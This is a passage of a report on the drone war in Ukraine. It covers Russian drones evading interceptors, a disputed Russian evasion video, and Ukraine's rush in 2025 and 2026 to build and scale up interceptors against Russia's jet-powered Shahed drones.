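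A new device does not always help. Ukrainian operators shot down one Gerbera, fitted with two cameras to watch for interceptors, before it began to evade them, according to Militarnyi's *Ukrainian Military Shoots Down UAV with Two Anti-Aircraft Drone Detection Cameras*. Russians have published a video in which one reconnaissance drone supposedly escapes 16 interceptors. Defence24's *Ukrainians found a way to deal with Russian jet-powered drones* (2026) argues that the video is probably spliced together from several drones' flights, citing a drone unit's marking that appears in it and blurred flight data. The clips also usually end just as the interceptor arrives, so the interceptors' attacks may have succeeded.

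The jets forced a larger change. Ukraine had expected them, and Andrii Hrytsenyuk, head of Brave1, a state body that funds defence technology, said that it began paying teams to work on the problem in the summer of 2025 (UA.NEWS's *Ukraine is using seven types of interceptor drones against Shahed jet drones*). A year later, the weapons were not ready. At a test in early July 2026, many of the new interceptors were hard to control at speeds that sometimes exceeded 400 kilometres an hour, and some crashed. Russia raised its launches of fast drones from about 450 in June to 2,850 in August, according to Ukrainian military data that Reuters saw.

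Ukraine then made quick progress, at least on a small scale. On 14 August the first jet-powered interceptors were in combat tests but had no confirmed kills, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Ukrainian interceptor drones for Shahed jets already undergoing combat testing* (2026). A month later President Zelensky announced a hit but said the interceptor's control still needed refining (Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine has 'successfully tested' new interceptor against Russian jet-powered drones, Zelensky says*). By October Ukraine was using seven types, and Fedorov said one of the newest had gone from idea to successful tests in a month.

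Software can change even faster. The Merops engineers reportedly needed two weeks to respond to the Shaheds' evasive turns. Engineers are also most likely to skip retesting when an update is quick, so they may not notice that the system has lost an ability it had before.

Production takes longer than design or software. Hrytsenyuk said that the previous generation of interceptors took half a year to scale up, and that orders for the new ones had long since passed a thousand. If production grows at the same pace, the new interceptors will be plentiful around the spring of 2027, and by then Russia may have changed its drones again. Ukrainian intelligence estimates that Russia makes about 3,000 jet-powered drones a month. Even if every interceptor hit, a thousand of them would destroy only about ten days of that production.
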